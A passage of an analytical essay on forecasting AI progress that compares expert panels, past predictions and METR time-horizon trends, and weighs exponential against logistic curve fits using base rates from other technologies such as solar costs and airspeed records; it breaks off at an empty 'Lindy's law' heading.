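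The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly asks the same people specific questions. Its *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 1,022 members of the public. The experts included computer scientists, economists, people from industry and staff of policy think tanks. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the great majority of the panel's forecasts predicted far slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence imply. About half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the typical panelist was far less sure than a single median date suggests.

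One of these forecasts has already come due. In August and September 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In November 2026 mathematicians and AI together proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster who says 60% can't be called wrong when the event happens, but the timing is awkward. If the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 implies

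1 − 0.4^(1.2 ÷ 15.3) ≈ 7%

by November 2026, and less if the experts expected the chance to grow as AI improved. It is only one event, and a 7% chance comes up now and then.

A summary of a panel's answers can add the summarizer's impressions to the panel's own. In February 2026 the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report differed greatly from the blog post about it.

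### The AI100 panel's judgement on scaling

The Stanford AI100 report of November 2026 also presents expert opinion, but the experts wrote it together. Its 12-member panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, answers 12 standing questions about the field. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's conclusions. The first is that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", and that developers are therefore turning to reasoning and to "inference-time compute", the computing a model uses while working on an answer.

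The panel's evidence for this is the shortage of data and the cost of computing, both inputs. None of the 12 conclusions refers to a measure of ability that has stopped rising. The panel also believes that AI "is not yet paying its way", a phrase Constantin quotes, because its effects don't show up in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. That could matter if investors lose patience, but it concerns profits rather than what the models can do.

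In its last conclusion, the panel acknowledges that even five years ago, few people predicted where AI would be today, and that if the pace holds, the next five years should be just as surprising. This seems inconsistent with newspaper headlines about scaling reaching its limits. The panel's view on scaling is best read as a well-informed warning about inputs, which nobody will be able to grade because it gives no date or probability.

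### GPT-5 and the disappointment of August 2025

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators took it as a sign that progress had stalled. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote that the idea that general AI was imminent had effectively been proven wrong. GPT-5 was a modest improvement on o3, which OpenAI had released only in April, and people had waited more than two years for a successor to GPT-4.

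In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, checked the impression against METR's time horizons. He put their doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, which makes progress in 2025 about 50% faster than the long-run average. Greenblatt warned that the 2025 figure might reflect a single jump when o3 came out, with growth close to the old rate since, but neither reading looks like a plateau.

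Greenblatt was nonetheless disappointed, because he had thought that very fast progress was quite likely in 2025, perhaps enough to reach a horizon of eight hours by the summer. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years. So GPT-5 fell short of what people had hoped for but was still on or above the trend. A single release is also poor evidence about the frontier. One reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that OpenAI had aimed for the smallest model that could match its competitors, to undercut them on price.

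His forecast of steady progress now looks too cautious, at least for one company. METR estimated an acceleration at Anthropic that began in October 2025, two months after he wrote. The estimate uses a different measure, and his 2029 forecast is still unresolved, but he had read the data carefully and still became less bullish shortly before an acceleration.

### A record of hits and misses

Forecasts about AI have long been wrong in both directions, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, recalls Marvin Minsky's prediction in the 1970s that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years. Carlini, a security researcher who was about to join Anthropic, also says that until about 2021 he thought language models were fun toys with no practical use, and was fairly sure that training them to predict the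 next token could never produce more than a few coherent paragraphs.

Forecasting tournaments give cleaner evidence, since the questions have exact answers. In August 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best score that AI would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They predicted 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters. The most striking miss was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, to which superforecasters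 had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Shorter-term forecasts have done better. At the start of 2025, AI Digest, which explains AI to a general audience, asked several hundred people to predict where AI would stand at the end of the year. Their combined predictions were close to the actual results on most benchmarks, but respondents expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned.

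By contrast, AI 2027 initially overestimated progress. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, by mid-2025, but GPT-5 reached about 75% that August. In the scenario, AI takes over coding 23 months after publication. Its authors first reported that progress in 2025 was 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later revised the figure to 75%. At those rates, AI would take over coding in March 2028 or November 2027, respectively. Either date would be later than the scenario's, but a reader who expected a plateau would have predicted a much larger miss.

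Company leaders have made bolder predictions. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt says Anthropic is the only AI company he knows of with an official date for general AI, and explains why he doubts that date. In the comments on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a sceptic says Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said "two to three years" in 2023 and was still saying it 20 months later. The commenter compares this with Elon Musk's yearly promises of self-driving cars.

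| Made | Prediction | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Minsky: average human intelligence in 3 to 8 years | No such machine by 1990 | Too fast |
| 2015 to 2025 | Musk: full self-driving within about a year | Renewed nearly every year | Too fast |
| 2018 to 2021 | Carlini: language models have no practical use | Found them extremely useful at work by 2025 | Too slow |
| August 2021 | Professional forecasters: 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Too slow |
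| 2022 | Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold-level score in July 2025 | Too slow |
| August 2023 | Amodei: something like general AI in 2 to 3 years | Same wait predicted in 2025 | Too fast, or disputed |
| Late 2024 | Press reports: scaling has hit a "wall" | Large gains from reasoning models | Too slow |
| January 2025 | AI Digest's respondents: benchmarks and revenue for 2025 | Benchmarks close, revenue about double | Mixed |
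| March 2025 | Anthropic: AI as able as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027 | A few months left to run | Open |
| April 2025 | AI 2027: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | About 75% in August | Too fast |
| August 2025 | Commentators: GPT-5 shows a stall | Faster progress at Anthropic from October | Too slow |
| August 2026 | AI Futures Project's model: under 4% chance that AI speeds up AI progress 1.7-fold by November | METR's estimate implied 1.7 | Too slow |

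These forecasts are not a random sample, and people remember dramatic failures best. Still, most forecasts of a specific score or speed were too low, with AI 2027 as the main exception, while promises of human-level machines were too optimistic. Both can be true if AI keeps learning particular tasks sooner than people expect, but learning them brings it less close to human-level ability than people assumed. Minsky, Musk and Amodei also had research or companies to promote.

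Predictions that general AI will arrive soon can be graded earlier than predictions that it will arrive late. A forecast that it is three years away can be checked in three years, but the superforecasters' median in one survey was 2081, and nobody can prove that wrong until general AI arrives. Until then, a list of failed predictions will contain more premature dates than late ones, whichever forecasts turn out to be right. Carlini suggests that sceptics name in advance a specific thing that language models will never do, and admit they were wrong if a model does it.

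### Did extrapolation beat opinion?

On the few questions where both can be compared, simple extrapolation did at least as well as expert opinion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, and the next month METR put its time horizon at about an hour. Extrapolating from the release date with the historical doubling time of 210 days gives about 1 hour 40 minutes for the best model in early August. METR's figure for GPT-5 was about 2 hours 15 minutes. The extrapolation was a little low, but much closer than the eight hours Greenblatt had thought possible, although he gave that figure as an example of very fast progress and not as his central forecast.

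MATH is a less clear case. The best model scored 6.9% when the test appeared in March 2021, so Steinhardt's forecasters had no trend to extend. By the 2022 tournament there was a second score, 50.3%, and a straight line through the two reaches 100% before the end of 2023. The best models were near the maximum by mid-2025, an outcome superforecasters had given only a 9% probability. But two points are a very weak basis for a forecast, and nobody seems to have entered this one at the time. It is easy to find a line that would have worked once the answer is known. Other extrapolations have failed, including a sigmoid that predicted a levelling-off in early 2026.

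Expert forecasts of when general AI will arrive can't be fairly compared with extrapolation, because extrapolation gives a date only after somebody has judged which score or time horizon is enough. A fairer comparison is under way on a narrower question, the future value of METR's time horizon. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the LEAP panel's forecasts of this measure in its eighth round, published in June 2026. Their accuracy can be compared with that of a straight line drawn from the data available at the time.

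Extrapolation does worst on tasks where AI has not yet made any progress. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles that most people can solve and that its designers chose because AI could not. OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, released over five years, all scored zero on it. Extrapolating from those scores would have predicted zero indefinitely, but in December 2025 GPT-5.2 solved more than half of the puzzles.

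## What a curve fitted to past data can say about a plateau

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster first has to choose a curve, and some curves have a plateau built in. An exponential has none. Its formula is

E(t) = A × e^(rt),

where *t* is time, *A* is the value at time zero and *r* is the growth rate. The logistic curve, the standard sigmoid, has a ceiling *K*:

L(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m))).

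Here *m* is the inflection point, the date at which the curve has reached half its ceiling and is climbing fastest. Long before *m*, the 1 in the denominator is tiny beside the other term, so the logistic curve is almost identical to the exponential K × e^(r(t − m)). Someone who saw only the early data would draw this matching exponential. Dividing the logistic curve by it gives

L ÷ E = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(t − m))) = 1 − L ÷ K.

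The percentage by which the logistic curve falls below its matching exponential therefore equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. With a ceiling of 100 hours, the two curves compare as follows.

| Logistic curve (hours) | Matching exponential (hours) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 11.1 | 10% |
| 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 90 | 900 | 90% |

Measurements of AI are too rough to reveal the early gap between an exponential and an S-curve. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes, with a 95% interval from 117 to 480, or roughly a factor of two either way. The curves don't differ by a factor of two until the S-curve reaches its inflection point, at half its ceiling. As the S-curve rises from a tenth of its ceiling to that point, the matching exponential doubles 3.2 times, which takes nearly two years at seven months per doubling. Averaging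 over many models helps, but the forecaster doesn't know the true growth rate, and fitting a slightly slower exponential removes much of the early gap.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A consistent error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that multiplies every horizon equally shifts the trend line on a logarithmic chart without bending it. An error that grows with task length would bend the line, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out, because METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

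The height of the ceiling is even harder to estimate than the date of the inflection point. Rearranging the formula gives K = L ÷ (1 − L ÷ E). Suppose the exponential trend predicts 10 hours for a new model. A measurement of 8 hours implies a ceiling of 40 hours, 9 implies 90, 9.5 implies 190, and 10 implies no ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this sensitivity and the lack of any sign that growth is slowing as reasons for not fitting a logistic curve.

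### Turning points in epidemics

Epidemiologists have the same problem with a process they understand much better. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) modelled COVID-19 in Spain with equations for how people catch the virus, enter or leave lockdown, and recover or die. They fitted the model to case numbers up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into the strict lockdown, when growth had begun to slow.

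The model fit past data well, but its 95% range of forecasts ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth at a lower rate. Only 26% of the parameter values that fit the data led to a peak. Cases did peak, around 18 April, but Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the forecast may have been right about what would have happened under the original lockdown.

Better data would not have solved this problem. Castro and colleagues also used their equations to generate artificial case numbers, with no errors or gaps, for an epidemic that lockdown failed to contain. When they fitted the model to only the growth phase of these data, it still predicted a wide range of outcomes, including a 3% chance that the epidemic was under control.

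In the epidemiologists' model, lockdown can also slow growth from one exponential to another without producing a peak. A logistic curve can't take that shape, because in its formula every slowdown leads to a plateau. A forecaster who fits one to AI progress and reports a ceiling has assumed that the ceiling exists and estimated only its height. Spain's population set a known limit on how many people could be infected, but nobody knows of a comparable limit on the length of task that AI can do.

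### The Wharton sigmoid

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) nonetheless looked for an inflection point in METR's data and found one. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint appeared. The logistic curve's mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

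That comparison is much weaker than it looks. Ge and colleagues measured both errors in-sample, on the same 15 models they had used to fit the curves, so the errors measure only how well each curve describes the past. The sigmoid also had three adjustable numbers, while the exponential had two.

The curves were also fitted to minimise different errors. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid by minimising squared error in minutes. METR had minimised squared error in the logarithm of the horizon, but the comparison scores its curve in minutes too. On that scale, a 20% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes, counts about a thousand times as much as a 20% miss on the original GPT-4, which has a horizon of 5.4 minutes. The last few models therefore almost entirely determine the result. Castro and colleagues fitted their case numbers on a logarithmic scale to avoid giving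 too much weight to later dates.

Logarithms suit METR's data better because the uncertainty grows in proportion to the horizon. The 95% interval is about a factor of two either way for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A curve that typically misses by 5 minutes fits the data more closely than the measurements can justify. When METR revised its set of tasks eleven days before the preprint, GPT-5's horizon went from 138 minutes to 214.

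Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They say they wanted to offer a plausible alternative to continued exponential growth, which they also consider plausible. Their later version for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, makes the same argument and adds a call for better ways to evaluate forecasts. Its title, "Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", is firmer than the earlier one, which ended in a question mark.

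### What the next models did to the curve

A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. METR measured o3, released in April 2025, at 94 minutes and GPT-5, released that August, at 138 minutes. The fitted curve must therefore have been a little under two hours at its inflection point in June, which puts its ceiling a little under four hours. METR's next estimates were higher.

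| Model | METR's estimate published | Tasks | Horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (last in the fit) | November 2025 | Old | 2.9 | 1.4 to 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | Old | 4.8 | 1.8 to 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | Revised | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | Revised | About 12 | 5.3 to 66 |

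Astral Codex Ten puts the Wharton paper first in a list of sigmoids that people called too early. METR's figures support this verdict, but less strongly than a chart without error bars suggests. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5, published seven weeks before the preprint, was above the paper's ceiling, but the estimate's interval extended well below it.

Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against a plateau. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with the bottom of the interval above four. The revised tasks may explain part of the rise, since they added 55% to GPT-5's horizon. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion would put it at nearly six hours, just inside the interval. But Opus 4.6 also solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the set's 19 software tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more, which is hard to reconcile with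 a horizon that levels off below six.

The new models' results refuted the fitted sigmoid, but they didn't show that METR's long-run exponential was right, because it was too low as well. At the long-run doubling time, the horizon would have risen from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to about 7 in the two and a half months before Opus 4.6 came out. That is inside the interval but well below the 12 hours estimated for Opus 4.6. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. By March she expected more than 100 hours.

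### Stacked sigmoids

Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting, because it includes a reason for progress to stop. It splits a model's time horizon *h* into two parts:

h = γ₁ × b × (1 + γ₂ × r).

Here *b* is base ability, which comes mainly from pretraining, and *r* is reasoning ability, which counts only for models trained to work through a problem in steps before answering. The two γs are constants, and each ability follows its own sigmoid over time. In the fit, the inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, gains from pretraining began to slow about two months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and reasoning training kept total ability rising.

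The numerical support for this model has the same flaw as before. Ge and colleagues also tried a version in which both abilities grow exponentially, and its squared error was 2,875, against 204 for the version with sigmoids. When γ₂ is close to zero, the exponential version becomes a single exponential like METR's, which had an error of 340. If they had fitted the exponential version to minimise this error, it could not have done eight times worse than METR's curve. They fitted it to the models' results on individual tasks instead, and much of its error comes from that difference.

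The model's forecast also turned out too low. It stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a time horizon of about six and a half hours by that date, and Opus 4.6's central estimate had already passed that in February. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements using new tests that include much longer tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

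Ge and colleagues support the general idea with a theorem. Suppose that overall ability is the product of *k* technologies, each following a sigmoid from 0 to 1, with inflection points at times α, 2α and so on up to *k*α. Before the first inflection point, ability grows like e^(kx), where *x* is time. After the last, it is always between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum, so it has reached a plateau. In between, it is roughly

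exp(−(α ÷ 2) × (k − x ÷ α)²).

The growth rate implied by the middle formula is k − x ÷ α, which falls steadily towards zero, so their summary that exponential progress continues until the final inflection point overstates what the theorem shows. With three technologies and an initial doubling time of 7 months, the doubling time lengthens to about 10 months once the first technology has levelled off and 21 months after the second. METR's doubling times have instead shortened, from 197 days for the whole period since 2019 to 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

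The two-part model avoids this problem because of the 1 in its formula. Reasoning has no effect at first and then multiplies what is already there, so a new technology can speed up growth. Suppose three technologies arrive in succession, each raising ability tenfold before levelling off. On a logarithmic chart, ability rises from 1 to 1,000 in a slightly wavy but nearly straight line until the third technology levels off. You can't tell from that line whether a fourth is coming.

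This part of the argument holds even though both fitted curves failed. An exponential forecast assumes that researchers will keep finding new techniques as often as they have so far, which is reasonable but not guaranteed. Ge and colleagues say that determining whether another breakthrough is likely requires knowledge of the field. For someone without that knowledge, Astral Codex Ten suggests defaulting to Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last, on average, about as long again as it already has.

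Supporters of the argument can also avoid being proved wrong, because whenever progress continues past a predicted plateau, they can add another sigmoid and say that a breakthrough occurred. To make the claim testable, they would have to say beforehand what counts as a breakthrough and how far AI can get without one.

### Testing rival curves

The most direct way to compare curves is a held-out test. The forecaster hides some of the data, fits each curve to the rest and checks which one predicts the hidden data best. For forecasting, the hidden data should be the most recent, because a curve can fill gaps in the middle of a series well and still go wrong beyond the end. Ge and colleagues thought they had too little data for such a test. But by 4 February 2026, five days before the date on the preprint, METR had published figures for Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which could have been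 used for a small test.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested a new way of calculating time horizons on results from 26 AI models and 228 tasks. It used cross-validation, which hides different parts of the data in turn, and the new estimates did better than METR's. They also suggest that METR's scale is uneven. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

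An uneven scale can put bends in a trend that don't reflect the pace of AI research. The best models crossed the easy stretch of the scale between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, so some of the apparent acceleration in those years may come from the scale. But the scale can't explain the later growth, because the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 in the nine months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, a doubling time of less than four months on the harder stretch.

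When there is too little data to hide any, forecasters can use an information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers. Epoch AI has compared candidate curves for its own benchmark index. For a curve fitted by least squares, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = n × ln(mean squared error) + k × ln(n),

where *n* is the number of data points and *k* the number of adjustable numbers. The curve with the lower score wins. With 15 models, each extra adjustable number costs 2.7 points, so it has to cut the squared error by about a sixth to be worth adding.

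Putting the Wharton errors into this formula gives about 58 for the sigmoid and 93 for the exponential. Statisticians would normally treat a gap of 35 points as overwhelming evidence for the sigmoid, but the sigmoid failed almost at once. BIC corrects for the sigmoid's extra adjustable number but not for the other faults in the comparison. It assumes that errors are independent and about equally large for every AI model, which is badly wrong when errors are measured in raw minutes. It also assumes that each curve was fitted to minimize the error used in the formula, but METR fitted its exponential using a different measure of error.

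A cruder check is to look for runs of points on the same side of a curve, since points should scatter on both sides of a good fit. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* applies this check to an exponential that Mollick drew through scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test. The latest eight models all scored below the curve. The paper is right that the exponential fits poorly, but scores were near 94%, so the test was already close to saturation.

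### Breaks near the end of a series

The hardest question for any of these methods is whether a trend has just changed. Suppose a time horizon really doubles every six months, and each measurement can be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction. Two models released six months apart should differ by a factor of 2. If the first measurement is too high and the second too low, both by the full factor of 1.4, they will show almost no growth, and progress will seem to have reached a plateau. If the errors go the other way, the horizon will appear to quadruple, and progress will seem to have doubled in speed. Over three years the same errors matter much less, because the measured doubling time can only range from about 5 to 7 months.

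If models come out at regular intervals and their errors are independent, the uncertainty in a slope is inversely proportional to the length of the period raised to the power 1.5, so a slope measured over one year is about 15 times as uncertain as one measured over six. A line with a break also has two more adjustable numbers than a straight line, the date of the break and the new slope. BIC penalizes both, but a forecaster who tries every possible date is more likely to find a convincing break by chance.

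Evidence for any recent break in the trend depends on the newest measurements, which are also the least precise. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the lower end. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

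METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed since October 2025 has the same difficulty. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart in several ways to see what else would fit. One version has a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR argues against a jump alone, but dprkay finds that this combination fits the points quite well.

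Outsiders can't tell from the published data whether progress made a one-off jump or the trend became steeper. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Later models should help to distinguish the two. New releases would stay a constant distance above the old trend after a one-off jump, but would move further above it each time if the trend is now steeper.

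## How long trends lasted in other technologies

The newest measurements of AI can't show whether its trend is about to change, so it helps to know how long trends lasted in other technologies. Forecasters call this kind of evidence a base rate, meaning how often something happened in similar cases. The best data are on product costs.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, many industrial chemicals and beer. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which means fitting each formula to data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with the later data. They dropped one formula because it fitted past data well but forecast badly. The other five produced 37,745 forecast errors for them to analyze.

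Two simple rules forecast technology costs about equally well. A general version of Moore's law assumes that cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law, which was slightly more accurate, assumes that cost falls by the same percentage each time total production to date doubles. Typical forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and nearly 3 after twenty.

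### An honest error band

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the error band around such a forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which moves by a steady amount each year plus a random shock that never fades. A forecast made *τ* years ahead from *m* past yearly changes then has a mean squared error of

K² × (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m),

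where *K* is the typical size of the yearly shocks. The τ in the last bracket comes from future shocks piling up. The τ² ÷ m comes from having misjudged the trend's slope, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast looks further ahead than the record reaches back.

To test this, they made 6,391 hindcasts of up to twenty years, each using only six years of data. The squared errors were about twice what the formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After they corrected for this, the error bands matched the real errors well. Progress at the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast, but for forecasts of up to eleven years the bias was too small to distinguish from chance.

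By 2013, the price of solar modules had fallen steadily by about 10% a year for 33 years, to $0.82 per watt. Farmer and Lafond's inputs give a central forecast of $0.15 per watt for 2030, with a 95% range of $0.02 to $1.18. Despite the long decline, the forecast implies a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

The same method gives a rough error range for AI forecasts. If a time horizon has doubled every seven months for seven years, three more years at that rate would multiply it by 35. If the trend is as noisy as transistor prices were, the forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of 1.9, or about six months of progress. If it is as noisy as the cost of DNA sequencing, the error is a factor of 8.6, or about 22 months. The larger error is probably the safer assumption, since Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks.

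Both bands may still be too narrow. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. They report that their basic results hardly changed when they varied the selection. However, all their data are on costs and prices, which can fall for decades without the product doing anything new.

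### Jumps above the trend

Progress can also jump ahead of a trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends and measured each jump in years of progress at the old rate. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had a clear jump of at least a century. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power per weight.

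AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so its rate of 12 in 38, or 32%, is roughly an upper limit for technology in general. A separate count, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and assumed that a third of those jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives a rate of 8%. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' progress in the two AI trends it checked, which were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in image recognition when AlexNet, a neural network, won the main contest in 2012. For image recognition, it had only two earlier years to compare with.

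New inventions often changed the speed of progress and not just its level. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year until researchers discovered a new family of materials in 1986, and by 5.7 kelvin a year after that (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

The history of ship sizes shows that a good fit to an accelerating curve guarantees little about the next decade. British warships grew faster than exponentially, on a curve that reached infinite size in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship, was 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper curve. By many measures, nobody built a bigger ship for about forty years afterwards. The steepening curve in AI 2027's model also reaches infinity at a fixed date, although time horizons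 have no obvious limit comparable to a ship's need to float and fit into a harbour.

AI Impacts counted jumps, not plateaus, so its figures don't measure how often a trend stopped. Some trends did stop. After the Egyptians finished their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### Damped trends

Business forecasters have tested whether it pays to assume that trends will fade. A damped trend shrinks the expected growth in each future period by a constant factor φ, between 0 and 1. If the current trend adds *T* per period, the forecast adds φT in the next period, φ²T in the one after and so on, for a total of

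T × φ ÷ (1 − φ).

With φ = 0.9, the series grows by a total of nine times its current growth per period as it levels off, while with φ = 1 it continues in a straight line indefinitely.

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested damped trends, which flatten as the forecast extends further, on 1,001 series of sales, economic and population data. The average error was 16.2% with damping and 18.1% with a straight trend, and the gap was wider for longer forecasts. In M3, a later competition with 3,003 series, the fitting process chose some damping in 84% of cases, according to Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*. A method called Theta beat the damped trend in M3, but it is also cautious, because it extends only half the slope of a straight line. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) retested Theta on 1,000 monthly series from the 2018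 competition and found that it and another simple benchmark were still 7% to 9% better than assuming no change beyond the seasons.

This doesn't transfer neatly to AI. Most of the series were monthly or quarterly, with erratic trends. Gardner and McKenzie also looked closely at 20 yearly series, most of which had strong trends. Damping made almost no difference there, because the method fitted a φ of 1 (no damping) to about 80% of them. A rival system that damped every series forecast far too low on the strongly trending ones. AI's time horizons have grown steadily on a logarithmic scale, so fitting φ to the data would probably give a value close to 1.

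Using φ = 0.9 per seven-month doubling period anyway changes the near-term forecast less than one might expect. After 35 months the time horizon would be 13 times its present length, compared with 32 times without damping. It would eventually level off at 512 times its present length, which for a 12-hour horizon is about three working years.

The competitions give more reason to doubt forecasts of acceleration, because even a straight trend, which adds the same amount each period, overshot. Gardner and McKenzie thought an exponential trend was probably too dangerous to use automatically. Gardner also cites Steven Schnaars, who reviewed thirty years of published forecasts about new technologies and products and found the largest errors in those that assumed accelerating growth. Forecasts of AI scores have mostly been too low, so this is a reason for wider error bands, not later predicted dates.

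### Solar power, birth rates and airspeed

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander ranks solar power second among plateaus that forecasters called too early. In 2018, the main scenario of the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that yearly solar installations would decline steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). By 2025, the agency expected a record year of nearly 600 gigawatts, pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reported. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest figures, then again projected a flat line from there.

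The IEA has since forecast another plateau. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives average additions of 540 to 650 gigawatts a year in the agency's two scenarios, close to the 2025 level. The IEA may be right this time, since annual additions will eventually stop growing.

In countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline would slow, but it continued at the same pace. Alexander thinks the decline may have ended in South Korea last year, while it continues in Colombia and Chile.

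Airspeed is the counterexample, because its record has not been broken since 1976. Until then, each generation of engine had been replaced by a better one as it approached its limits, as when jets replaced propellers, and the record had reached about 3,500 km/h. A faster aircraft would have needed another kind of engine, and nobody wanted one enough to pay for it. Progress did not slow gradually before it stopped. AI Impacts found that it had sped up eightfold two decades earlier, with the record rising by 16 mph a year until 1956 and by 129 mph a year from then until 1976.

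Alexander picked these cases to make a point, so they can't show how often people call a plateau too early. Other cases would give a different impression. Farmer and Lafond note that American forecasters underestimated the cost of nuclear power by roughly a factor of three for several decades. A study of the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine, found that the agency badly underestimated solar but was largely accurate on total energy demand.

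### Lindy's law

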